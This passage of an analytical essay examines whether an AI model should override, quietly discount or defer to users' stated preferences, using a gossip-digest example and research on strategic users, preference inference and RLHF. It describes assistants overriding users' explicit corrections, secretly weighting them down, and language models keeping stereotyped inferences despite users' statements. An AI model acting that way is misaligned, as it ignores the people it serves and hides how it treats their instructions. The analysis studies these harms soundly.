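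Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of information and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of its conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49% of its own. Ellis and Huang think the companies' training methods may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

An assistant that always sided with a user's past choices over their prompt would have been wrong in about 44% of the cases where the two Claude agents disagreed. The agents disagreed on 25% of the later decisions, and because there were only two lotteries to choose from, one agent was right each time. The agent given the past choices was three percentage points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, and the agent given the prompt in about 11.

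Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar gap with email. Fifty people made 750 comparisons between pairs of emails, choosing which one they would rather have AI help them answer. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relation to their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort a reply would take. A rule that weighted the factors as participants ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights taken from participants' behavior predicted 61.3%. The behavioral weights seem to come from the same comparisons used to test them, which would inflate their accuracy.

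In both experiments, the verbal task was harder than denying an inference. A user who says "6, not 8" only has to know how much they like gossip. Lai and colleagues asked people what drove their choices, and someone can be right that they want help with an email but wrong about why. Ellis and Huang asked subjects to describe a rule for lotteries they hadn't yet seen.

Neither experiment tests the main attraction of overriding, which is that it makes lying useless. Ellis and Huang's subjects had no reason to lie, because a misleading prompt would only have made the agent choose worse lotteries for them. They had no reason to distort their choices either. The experiment compares sincere statements with sincere choices, so it can't show which would be more reliable if people were trying to steer the assistant. Ellis and Huang leave to later research cases where people's words and choices diverge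 because they want to look good or give too much weight to immediate pleasures.

The match rate measures how well an agent predicts a user's choices, which may differ from how well it serves the user. If a user reads gossip every evening and regrets it every morning, an agent that correctly predicted that choice every evening would score 100%.

### Losing the true corrections

An assistant that overrides denials ignores honest ones along with dishonest ones. Suppose it infers that ten users each want 8, and all ten say they want 6. Nine are telling the truth, and the tenth wants 8 but is embarrassed to admit it. Overriding produces a total loss of 36, because nine people each lose 4. Deferring produces a loss of 4, all of it for the user who lied. With these numbers, overriding does better only if more than half of the denials are false.

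Users also have no reason to be careful with reports that have no effect, so the reports become useless even for checking the assistant's accuracy.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less often than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. For example, a user might dislike gossip about celebrities' children but enjoy other gossip. If the assistant's model uses a single number for all gossip, the user's requests will look erratic, and the assistant may dismiss them as mistakes. In the simulations, including irrelevant details in the model did much less harm, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them.

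Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first several orders without question and checks whether each is consistent with some set of tastes its model can represent. If too many are not, it keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was incomplete, and equally well when the model was complete. But the check needs meaningful orders, and the human has a reason to give them only while the robot is obeying. An assistant that overrides users from the first day never gets this evidence. If it let users overturn an inference with proof, it would no longer be overriding them.

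### Misreporting through conduct

Overriding stops users from steering the assistant with what they say, but they can still steer it with what they do. Suppose the assistant counts the gossip items a user reads on one day, assumes they want two more than that, and sends that many each day for the next seven days. A user who wants 6 items and reads 6 then gets 8 a day, for a total loss of 28. If they read only 4 on the first day, they miss two items they would have enjoyed, which is a loss of 4, and then get exactly 6 a day. Reading less reduces their total loss from 28 to 4, but their reading history now understates their interest in gossip.

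Misleading the assistant this way hurts the user more than lying to it, which limits how far people will go. If the assistant sent the inferred number for only one day, the user would do best to read 5, losing 1 on each day. The user would lose 4 on the second day by reading 6, or 4 on the first day by reading 4. But missing items is still wasteful, because a deferring assistant would have sent 6 every day and the user would have lost nothing.

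Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States and found that about 60% did something to influence which videos they would see later. One user watched every video in the categories they wanted to see more of to the end, even if it didn't interest them, and skipped videos in the categories they didn't want.

Haupt and colleagues also show that users can have a reason to do this even if the system is designed only to benefit them. In their example, a minority of users like mainstream and niche videos equally, while the majority like mainstream videos and a third kind that the minority dislike. The system predicts from early viewing which group a user belongs to. Watching mainstream videos makes minority users look like the majority, so if they care enough about later recommendations, they skip all the mainstream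 videos, including ones they would enjoy. They also watch every niche video, including ones they dislike. The system then infers that the minority's tastes are more extreme than they are.

Haupt and colleagues point out that explicit feedback avoids this trade-off. A user who can press a button to ask for less of something doesn't have to skip a video they would enjoy to send that message. If an assistant overrides what users tell it, explicit feedback loses this advantage.

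Switching to a different kind of evidence may not help for long. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a platform that responds to users rationing their likes by measuring how long they linger over each post. Once users find out, they change how they scroll, and the platform has to look for another signal.

Cen and colleagues also found that strategic behavior can temporarily help a platform whose aims are close enough to the user's, because it supplies information the platform would otherwise miss. Problems arise when the platform changes its algorithm or uses the data for something else. The user who reads 4 items to get 6 is well served as long as the assistant keeps adding two. If its developers fix this error and have it send the number the user reads, the digest will get worse for this user, who will receive 4 items instead of 6.

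An assistant could try to correct for the distortion by adding back what users hold back, but users differ in how much they bother to adjust. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this problem for decisions such as lending, where people adjust their behavior to get a better deal. They assume that

observed conduct = η + mβγ

where η is what a person would do naturally, β is how strongly the decision depends on conduct, γ is how readily that person games the rule, and m is how easy the conduct is to manipulate. Suppose m = 1, and η and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If the decision-maker wants to match η and corrects for the average amount of gaming, the expected loss is

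(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing conduct, and the second is the loss from people distorting it. Taking conduct at face value (β = 1) gives a loss of 1, no better than ignoring it. The best value of β is about 0.59, with a loss of about 0.29. These numbers don't apply to the digest, because everyone in this model wants to push the decision in the same direction. But in the digest too, relying more on conduct gives people more reason to distort it.

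How much this matters depends on how many users would change their behavior to influence the assistant. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that strategic behavior by users of recommendation systems will be fairly limited, if it exists at all, but people did adapt their behavior in a music-player experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). The prediction is more plausible for a system that also responds to complaints. If an assistant ignores everything its users say, changing what they read is the only way they can influence it.

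### Why conduct alone does not reveal preferences

Users' behavior alone wouldn't show what they want, even if they never changed it to influence the assistant. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts. The reward function, R, describes how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns these values into behavior, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R).

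Suppose a user reads 8 gossip items a day. They may want 8, or they may want 6 and read two more out of boredom, or want 10 and stop early out of guilt. All three explanations fit the same reading history. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function can be reconciled with any behavior by some planner, meaning some way of turning values into actions, since a planner could ignore the person's values and produce that behavior anyway. More observation doesn't help, because their result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

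Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any full explanation of someone's behavior contains enough information to generate that behavior. With a few more lines of code, one can add that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing and act this way regardless. These absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic one is probably longer, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large those are.

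Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's real preferences from their opposites. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in the realistic explanation gives a person who hates everything they seem to like and always does what they least want. This explanation predicts the same behavior and takes hardly any more code to write down.

This argument's results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that human biases are complex and that researchers have long failed to find a simple theory of them.

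An assistant deciding whether to override a user may be 99% sure, after a year of observation, that the user will read 8 items if it sends them. That doesn't make it 99% sure that 8 items suit the user. To infer what suits the user from what they read, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A user who says "I only read those while waiting for the train" accepts the assistant's record of what they read but rejects its assumption about why. Observing the same reading for another year wouldn't show which of them was right.

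The assistant may also cause the behavior that it mistakes for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that they like it. Similarly, a user may read 8 items because the digest contains 8, and the assistant may conclude that they want 8. If it also ignores their denials, it may never discover the error.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Users have tastes and weaknesses for tricks such as cliffhangers. Both affect what users watch, but users benefit only when a video suits their tastes. A system that had complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something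 else. A system that chose the video best suited to their tastes got them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off. The size of the harm depends on how Gorman and Armstrong scored a mediocre video. Still, the example shows that a system that treats watching a video as liking it could predict behavior very well while serving people badly.

None of this proves that the assistant should defer to the user. Speaking is behavior too, so inferring a preference from a denial also requires assumptions. The assistant has to assume that people usually know how much gossip they like and usually say so. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But their result does remove the argument that the assistant should override users because conduct is objective evidence and words are only opinion.

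Still, people infer each other's preferences from behavior all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. Nearly everyone would assume that this person is angry, without noticing that they had assumed anything. An assistant could learn many such assumptions from human judgments. If a user reads gossip every day, searches for more and sends it to friends, the assistant can reasonably infer that they like gossip, even if other explanations are possible in theory.

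These assumptions are less reliable when people disagree about whether a habit reflects a taste or a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Tapping on headlines at a station could be either, and the user's denial is some evidence that it was a lapse. Ordinary assumptions may well justify an estimate of 8 before the user says anything, but they give the assistant much less reason to insist on 8 after the user asks for 6.

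## Quietly discounting what the user says

An assistant that has inferred 8 and is told 6 can treat both numbers as evidence and use a number in between, without telling the user. If users report sincerely, this is often more accurate than accepting their number or keeping the inferred one. Once users learn that the assistant discounts what they say, they have a reason to exaggerate, and much of the extra accuracy disappears.

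### Averaging two uncertain numbers

As before, suppose an assistant's estimates are always off by 2 items and a user's reports are always off by 1. The assistant has a loss of 4 if it overrides the user and 1 if it defers. If both are too high as often as too low, and their errors are unrelated, the assistant does better than with either choice by giving the report a weight of 0.8 and its own estimate a weight of 0.2. Its expected loss is then 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4, or 0.8.

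The best weight on the report is

w = Vₛ/(Vₛ + Vᵣ)

where Vₛ is the average squared error of the inference and Vᵣ is that of the report. A Bayesian, meaning someone who revises beliefs by the laws of probability, would choose the same weight if both errors followed normal distributions and there was no other evidence. If the report and the inference are equally reliable, w is ½ and averaging halves the expected loss.

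Averaging can even correct a mistake completely. The user who has forgotten the evenings of gossip sincerely asks for 4 items, and an assistant that has inferred 8 and gives each number half weight sends 6, which is the right number. This only works if the user doesn't know the rule, because otherwise they would say 0 to get the 4 items they believe they want.

### Exaggerating to compensate

The outcome under discounting is a = wr + (1 − w)s. A user who knows w and s can therefore get exactly what they want by reporting

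r = (θ − (1 − w)s)/w

This report overshoots the user's true preference by (1 − w)/w times the gap between that preference and the estimate. At half weight the user exaggerates by the whole gap, and at quarter weight by three times the gap. A user who wants 6 items when the assistant has inferred 8 faces these choices:

| Weight on the report | Outcome if the user says 6 | Best report | Outcome of the best report |
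|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.2 |

If the assistant gives the user's answer a weight below 0.25, the user would have to report a negative number to get as little gossip as they want. The scale doesn't allow negative numbers, so they get too much gossip whatever they answer.

Quiet discounting also gives users who trust the assistant a worse digest than users with the same taste who have worked out the rule. At half weight, a user who wants 4 items and says so gets 6, the same as a user who wants 6 and exaggerates.

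Users can work out the rule by trial and error. A user who says 6 and gets 7, then says 5 and gets 6 on some days and 7 on others, will probably try 4.

Users may also exaggerate when they only suspect that the assistant discounts what they say. Suppose a user wants 6 and thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant will average their report with its own estimate of 8, and a 25% chance that it will use their report as given. Their best whole-number report is 5, which has an expected squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.75 for reporting 6.

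### How distrust feeds on itself

Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0.8, which is right for users who are off by 1 and report sincerely. Users discover the weight and exaggerate by a quarter of the gap between their taste and the estimate. The developers then survey some users, in a way that doesn't affect anyone's digest, and find that the reports were less accurate than they had assumed. If they treat the extra error as random, they lower the weight to 0.69. Users now have to exaggerate more to get the same digest, so the reports look even less accurate in the next survey. Further rounds bring the weight down to 0.58, 0.44, 0.25 and 0.07, at which point the assistant almost ignores what users report, even though they know their own tastes better than it does.

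To see where these numbers come from, let x be (1 − w)/w, and let k be the users' squared error divided by the assistant's, which is ¼ here. Each revision replaces x with

k(1 + x)² + x²

The x² comes from deliberate exaggeration, and the other term comes from users' honest mistakes about their tastes, which exaggeration magnifies. The spiral stops by itself only if k is at most ⅛. For example, if users were off by only half an item, the weight would settle at about 0.93. The calculation ignores the ends of the scale, which would slow the last few steps.

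The developers might notice that reports tend to err in the direction away from the estimate. They could then subtract the exaggeration before averaging, but users who expected this correction would exaggerate further to cancel it.

### When the user can't see the estimate

A user who doesn't know the assistant's estimate, s, does best to use its expected value in the formula. Someone who wants 6 and believes the assistant is right on average expects an estimate of 6, so their best report is 6. Hiding the estimate can therefore keep reports honest, even though the assistant still discounts them. The user's digest will vary with the assistant's errors, but no other report would improve it on average.

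But users have good reason to doubt that the estimate is right on average for them. An assistant that knows little about someone will usually guess that they resemble other people. Suppose the average user wants 5 items, and estimates tend to fall halfway between a user's real taste and 5. If the assistant gives equal weight to its estimate and what the user says, a user who wants 6 items should say 6.5, and one who wants 2 should say 0.5. Everyone with unusual tastes therefore has a reason to exaggerate them.

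Hiding the estimate is also less useful once a user objects to it, because they must know something about it to object. A user who wants 6 items, and knows only that the assistant has inferred 7, 8 or 9, still does best to say 4, and will get 5.5, 6 or 6.5. So uncertainty about the size of the error makes exaggerating somewhat riskier, but doesn't remove the reason for it.

### The model selection curse

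So far the assistant has discounted reports because its developers doubted them. The statistical method it uses to make predictions might also lead it to discount them. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) show in *The Model Selection Curse* that users can then benefit from lying, even if the assistant's only aim is to predict what suits them.

In their model, the user reports a fact about themselves, such as whether they have visited a celebrity-news site. Visitors and non-visitors may want different amounts of gossip, but nobody knows how different. The assistant has one noisy observation of what a visitor wants, y₁, and one of what a non-visitor wants, y₀, both taken from other people. It chooses a baseline b₀ and an effect of visiting b₁ to minimise

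(y₀ − b₀)² + (y₁ − b₀ − b₁)² + C(b₁)

It then sends b₀ items to a user who claims to be a non-visitor and b₀ + b₁ to one who claims to be a visitor.

The first two terms measure how badly the formula fits the data. C is a penalty for using the user's answer at all, for giving it a large effect, or both. Statisticians call this penalised regression. Without the penalty, the formula would fit the two observations perfectly, including their errors, and so might predict badly for anyone else. With it, the assistant ignores the user's answer and sends everyone the average of the two observations, unless those observations are far enough apart.

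For example, suppose non-visitors want 5 items and visitors want 6. Each observation is 1 too low with probability ¾ and 3 too high with probability ¼, so it is right on average. The penalty is a fixed charge of 8 for using the answer, which means that the assistant uses it only if the observations differ by at least 4. There are four possible samples:

| Observed non-visitor wants | Observed visitor wants | Probability | Sent to a user who says "visitor" | Sent to a user who says "non-visitor" |
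|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9/16 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 3/16 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 1/16 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 3/16 | 9 | 4 |

A visitor who wants 6 items doesn't know which sample the assistant has. But their answer affects the digest only if the sample shows 4 and 9, so they can decide as if it did. In that case, they get 9 items and a loss of 9 if they answer honestly, or 4 items and a loss of 4 if they lie. Across all four samples, their expected loss is about 3.4 if they are honest and 2.5 if they lie.

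Eliaz and Spiegler call the case in which the visitor's answer matters the "pivotal event" and compare their result to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder who wins an oil field is often the one who overestimated its value most, so a sensible bidder considers what winning would imply about their estimate. Similarly, the assistant uses the visitor's answer only when its data greatly overstate how much gossip visitors want.

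If everyone is honest, the penalty reduces the average loss across the two groups from 3 to about 2.5, so the assistant isn't making a mistake by applying it. But only non-visitors benefit, and honest visitors do slightly worse than they would without it.

This example depends on the skewed errors. Suppose instead that each observation is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The assistant then uses the answer only when it has observed a visitor who wants 8 and a non-visitor who wants 3. It still exaggerates the difference between the groups, but 8 and 3 are equally far from 5.5, the true midpoint between the groups. Since 6 is closer to 8 than to 3, a visitor who wants 6 should be honest. With the skewed errors, the choice was between 9 and 4, whose midpoint is 6.5, so 6 was closer to 4.

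Eliaz and Spiegler prove that honesty is best whenever the errors are symmetric. Every pair of errors then has an equally likely counterpart that produces the same difference between the observations but makes the midpoint wrong by the same amount in the other direction. The midpoint is therefore right on average, even when the difference is large enough for the assistant to use the answer.

They also prove that honesty is best if the data contain no errors, or if there is no penalty. The no-penalty result depends on having the same number of observations for each group. If the assistant has much more data on non-visitors, a visitor may prefer to pose as a non-visitor, because the resulting digest is less erratic, even though it is slightly wrong on average.

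More data doesn't always solve the problem. If the penalty per observation stays the same as the sample grows, the assistant uses the answer less and less often, but the user can still gain by lying when the assistant does use it, as happens with the numbers above. In practice, statisticians usually reduce the penalty as they collect more data. Eliaz and Spiegler left open whether this reduction is fast enough to remove the incentive to lie.

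They acknowledge that few users would reason through pivotal events. But a user could delete the browser cookies that record their visits and see whether the digest improved. Companies could also sell advice on what to tell such systems, as they already sell advice on ranking higher in search engines.

Symmetric errors offer less protection when the assistant asks about several traits. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) show in *On incentive-compatible estimators* that users can then benefit from lying even if the data contain no errors, because the traits with small effects that the formula leaves out can add up to a large mistake.

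For instance, suppose everyone wants at least 4 gossip items, visiting celebrity-news sites adds 2, and three minor habits add 1 each. Half of the people in the data have each trait, in every combination. The penalty is large enough to exclude the minor habits from the formula but not the visits, so the formula adds the habits' average effect, 1.5 items, for everyone. A visitor with none of these habits wants 6 items but gets 7.5. If they deny visiting the sites, they get 5.5, which is much closer to what they want.

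Whether a user should lie depends on what they believe about the traits. Eliaz and Spiegler find that honesty is best for a user who thinks each trait is equally likely to raise or lower the ideal number, and whose beliefs about different traits are independent. If the user expects the traits to shift the ideal number in the same direction on average, honesty is best only if they have a fairly balanced mix of traits. So a user gains by deleting cookies only if they have relatively few. Such a user resembles the visitor without the minor habits, who gets too much because the formula treats them as more typical than they are.

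In *Should Humans Lie to Machines?*, Caner and Eliaz (2024) give a more reassuring result for Lasso, a popular kind of regression that penalises the size of each effect. If the penalty stays above a certain threshold, users have no reason to misreport once the sample is large enough.

A larger penalty helps, even though the penalty caused the trouble in the earlier examples. *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning* (Caner and Eliaz, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains why. There may be hundreds of traits, sometimes more than there are people in the data. If the penalty is too small, many irrelevant traits enter the formula by accident, and a user who expects this can cancel their effects by reporting zero for each. Even a penalty that lets the estimated effects approach the true ones as the sample grows may be too small to prevent this.

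They also ran simulations with penalties chosen to keep users honest. With 500 traits and 400 people in the data, an honest user's average squared loss was about 24. Misstating every trait by 5 raised it to 334, but misstating every trait by 0.2 raised it only from 24.4 to 24.7. These tests reveal little about the lies users would be tempted to tell, because a user trying to cancel an expected error would misstate only some traits, and each by a different amount. The main reason to expect honesty here is the theorem, which holds for large samples but gives no exact minimum size.

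### When many people train one model

An assistant's predictions also depend on what other people have reported. If ten readers share a digest and the assistant averages their requests, each request has a weight of 0.1. A reader who wants 6 when the other nine say 8 will say 0 and get 7.2, as will someone whose own assistant has inferred 8 and gives their report a weight of 0.1.

The scale limits how much this reader can achieve by exaggerating, but people who train a language model have more ways to exaggerate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when raters disagree and each tries to steer the model towards their own tastes.

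Suppose one rater cares only about humour and another only about detail. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on humour and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A is worth ½ to each, for a total of 1, and B is worth ¾ in total, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. The first rater can change this by pretending to dislike detail as much as they like humour. A then seems worthless to them, its apparent total falls to ½, and the method chooses B. The first rater gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second gets nothing.

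Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two recent methods for learning from raters who disagree are vulnerable to this sort of lie, and that a single rater can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. In their example, one strategic rater gets a tiny benefit from answer B, while every other rater mildly prefers answer A. B is also full of something nobody cares about, such as emojis. The strategic rater claims to care intensely about emojis, so the method chooses B, and the total benefit falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The example is extreme, since the honest raters' preferences are so mild that together they only match the strongest preference one person could report. But it shows that people can exaggerate about things that don't matter to them as well as things that do.

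One could require a strategyproof (incentive-compatible) method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value for k raters. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which in this setting leaves essentially two options, always following one rater or always choosing between the same two outputs. Following one rater can do badly because their favourite output may be worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while another is worth almost 1 to everybody. Choosing between two fixed outputs can do badly because both may be worthless. The 1/k limit describes the worst case, so raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

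Their proposed remedy estimates each rater's tastes separately and takes the median for each feature of the outputs, which limits exaggeration for the same reason a median vote does. It then trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable estimates that fit the data. Raters can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can make the method favour a feature that most raters dislike. That gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, if those comparisons cover the possible outputs well.

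The total benefit is guaranteed to approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but only if the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. The method also assumes that the model can vary each feature without affecting the others. This excludes the choice between A and B, where more humour meant less detail. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test the method on real raters.

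### Whether language models discount self-descriptions

A language model can give weight to cues that conflict with what a user has said, even though nobody sets a value of w in it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for this in 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In some of the conversations, the user stated their age, gender, race or social class at the start, then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a different group. For example, one user introduced himself as a man and then discussed clothing design.

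The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's internal activations to see which group the model associated with the user. The models mostly retained what the user had said when the topics were neutral, but when the topics clashed with it, the results varied by model and group. For users who described themselves as white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe for Gemma indicated the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama was more reliable, but its probe indicated the wrong gender up to 39% of the time.

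When the simulated user asked a direct question, such as "What is my gender?", the models rarely named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user, revealed more. After a clash, Gemma's answers to these mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often, depending on the genders involved. A user who checked by asking directly would probably conclude that Gemma had taken their word for it.

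The changes in Gemma's answers are stronger evidence than the probe results. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes only on users' introductions, so in a conversation about clothing design a probe might partly be detecting the topic. The conversations also differ from a denial because users described their identity, not a preference, and did so before the conflicting cues appeared. They therefore never told the model that it had guessed wrong.

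Neplenbroek and colleagues also found a way to reduce the effect. When they adjusted the models' internal activations towards the stated group, that group became the model's most probable description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If the adjustment was too strong, the models answered with only the name of the group. The method also requires someone to decide in advance that the user's statement should prevail, a decision that quiet discounting leaves unclear.

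Newer models also infer a lot about users from a few facts. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for things such as a dating profile, a birthday present and a description of the user's home. Another model then judged whether the facts supported each claim about the user, and agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample of 400 claims. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims were stereotypes or inventions.

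The tasks explain some of this, because nobody can describe a stranger's home from their job and hobbies without guessing. The rate was 58% for that task and 27% for the birthday present task. But the models were also less cautious when they used what they knew than when they listed it. When Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge found fault with fewer than 5% of the claims.

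In a small pilot that comes closer to testing denials, 12 models kept a written memory of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation and updated it after each message. The five models that added inferences fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them per round. Sun and colleagues found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For instance, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that inference after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

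The pilot had only two users, so it can't show how common this is. The instructions also told the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and a first trip to a big city only implies that the user doesn't have an urban lifestyle. A user who said "I don't live in a city" might have gotten the entry changed. Neither this pilot nor the conversations with the older models shows what happens when a user sees an inference and explicitly rejects it.

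Many users never see what an assistant has inferred about them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party, and then asked it about other subjects. Its answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. The study compared only a few answers, some of which would have differed by chance. Still, a user who received such answers would have no obvious inference to deny, and wouldn't know how much to exaggerate to cancel it out. The right amount would also vary between assistants, since Claude sided with people's written prompts more often than GPT-5.4 did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

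Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each item in an assistant's memory as something the user stated, something the assistant inferred from evidence, or something it generated without evidence. The assistant would then treat unsupported items as guesses. These labels would help a user find and object to an inference, but they wouldn't show how much weight the assistant gives the objection.

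## Denials that protect the user's image

A user who wants 6 gossip items may say they want 4 to bargain with the assistant (an outcome motive) or to avoid embarrassment (an image motive). If the assistant always does what users say, they have no reason to bargain, but they may still misreport to avoid embarrassment.

### Telling the two motives apart

One test is whether the user would still deny the preference if the outcome were already settled. Suppose the assistant has finished tomorrow's digest, with 8 gossip items, and won't use the user's answer for anything else. A user who was bargaining no longer has a reason to say 4, but an embarrassed user still does.

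Job applicants, by contrast, try to impress an AI system because it may affect whether they get the job, though this looks like concern for their image. The University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, of how people present themselves when they think an AI system is evaluating them. Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, says they try to seem analytical, rule-compliant and predictable. Most applicants would have little reason to keep presenting themselves this way once they had the job.

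The test can detect that a user wants to protect their image, but not how strongly. If the digest is settled, a denial can't make the digest worse, so even slight embarrassment is enough to cause one.

The direction of a misreport is another clue to its motive. Users who expect the assistant to average their answer with its own estimate will exaggerate away from that estimate, up or down. Users protecting their image move towards the respectable answer, whatever the estimate is. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that check people's answers against records of what they did. People who had done something disreputable often denied it, while people who hadn't done it rarely claimed they had. The pattern was reversed for respectable behavior such as voting. In a study of Ugandan firms, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax, though they may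 have feared a fine as well as disgrace.

### Who the denial is for

A user might deny something to protect their image in front of the assistant itself, but some people seem not to mind what an AI system thinks of them. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions described telling their companions things that other people would judge them for, and one said they held back less than they might with a therapist. *MimiTalk* (2025), which compares interviews led by people and by AI, reports that participants were more candid with the AI about sensitive subjects such as academic integrity.

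*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), which discusses research on conversational systems, finds that people often hold back because they feel the system is judging them. In one of the studies it cites, people were more willing to confide in an "algorithm" than in a person or an "AI assistant". Users might therefore admit fewer embarrassing things to an assistant with a name and a friendly manner than they would on a settings page.

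Even if the user doesn't care about the assistant's opinion, the company behind the assistant may keep the answer, and other people may see the record or its effects. One participant in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* made embarrassing searches only in private browsing mode because they expected to see related ads afterward.

Finally, users may deny a preference to protect their own self-image. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people can misreport even when they are certain that nobody will trace the answer to them, because admitting something would conflict with how they like to see themselves. An assistant's inference may make this worse. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses two people who learned something important about themselves from recommendation systems and treated the recommendations as a kind of testimony. A user who treats an inference that way may hear "you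 want 8 gossip items" as a remark about what sort of person they are, and reject it for that reason.

Promising privacy can help with only some of these audiences. Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, reviewed 121 experiments on ways to discourage self-flattering answers in surveys. Four tested giving people more anonymity, and none succeeded. Four is a small number, though, and people answering online surveys may already assume they are anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues add that stressing anonymity can backfire by alerting people that a question is sensitive.

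### Adding embarrassment to the digest

Suppose that each gossip item a user admits to wanting costs them k in embarrassment. Their total loss is then

(a − θ)² + kr

Let k be 2. The user still wants 6 items and the assistant has still inferred 8. Their best reports are:

| Policy | Report | Outcome | Loss from the digest | Embarrassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
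| Overriding | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Discounting at half weight, known to the user | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Discounting at half weight, unsuspected | 5 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |
| Fixed range of 5 to 10, known to the user | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a deferring assistant, a user who wants 6 items asks for 5. Asking for 6 would improve the digest by 1 but increase embarrassment by 2. Asking for 4 would reduce embarrassment by 2 but make the digest worse by 3. The assistant can't fix this by adding an item to every request, because the user would then ask for 4 and still get 5.

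With an overriding assistant, the user gets 8 items whatever they say, so they may as well deny any interest in gossip.

A user who knows about the discounting says 0 and gets 4 items. Without embarrassment, they would have said 4 and got 6. When the report has weight w, embarrassment lowers the user's best report by k/(2w²) and the outcome by k/(2w), unless the report reaches the end of the scale. With k = 2, embarrassment takes one item off both the report and the digest under deference, but four off the report and two off the digest at half weight. The user denies more at half weight because each item of denial removes only half an item from the digest.

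The fixed range works worse for embarrassed users than for others. A user who isn't embarrassed would say 6 and get 6, while an embarrassed user says 0 and still gets the 5 items they deny wanting, because 5 is the minimum.

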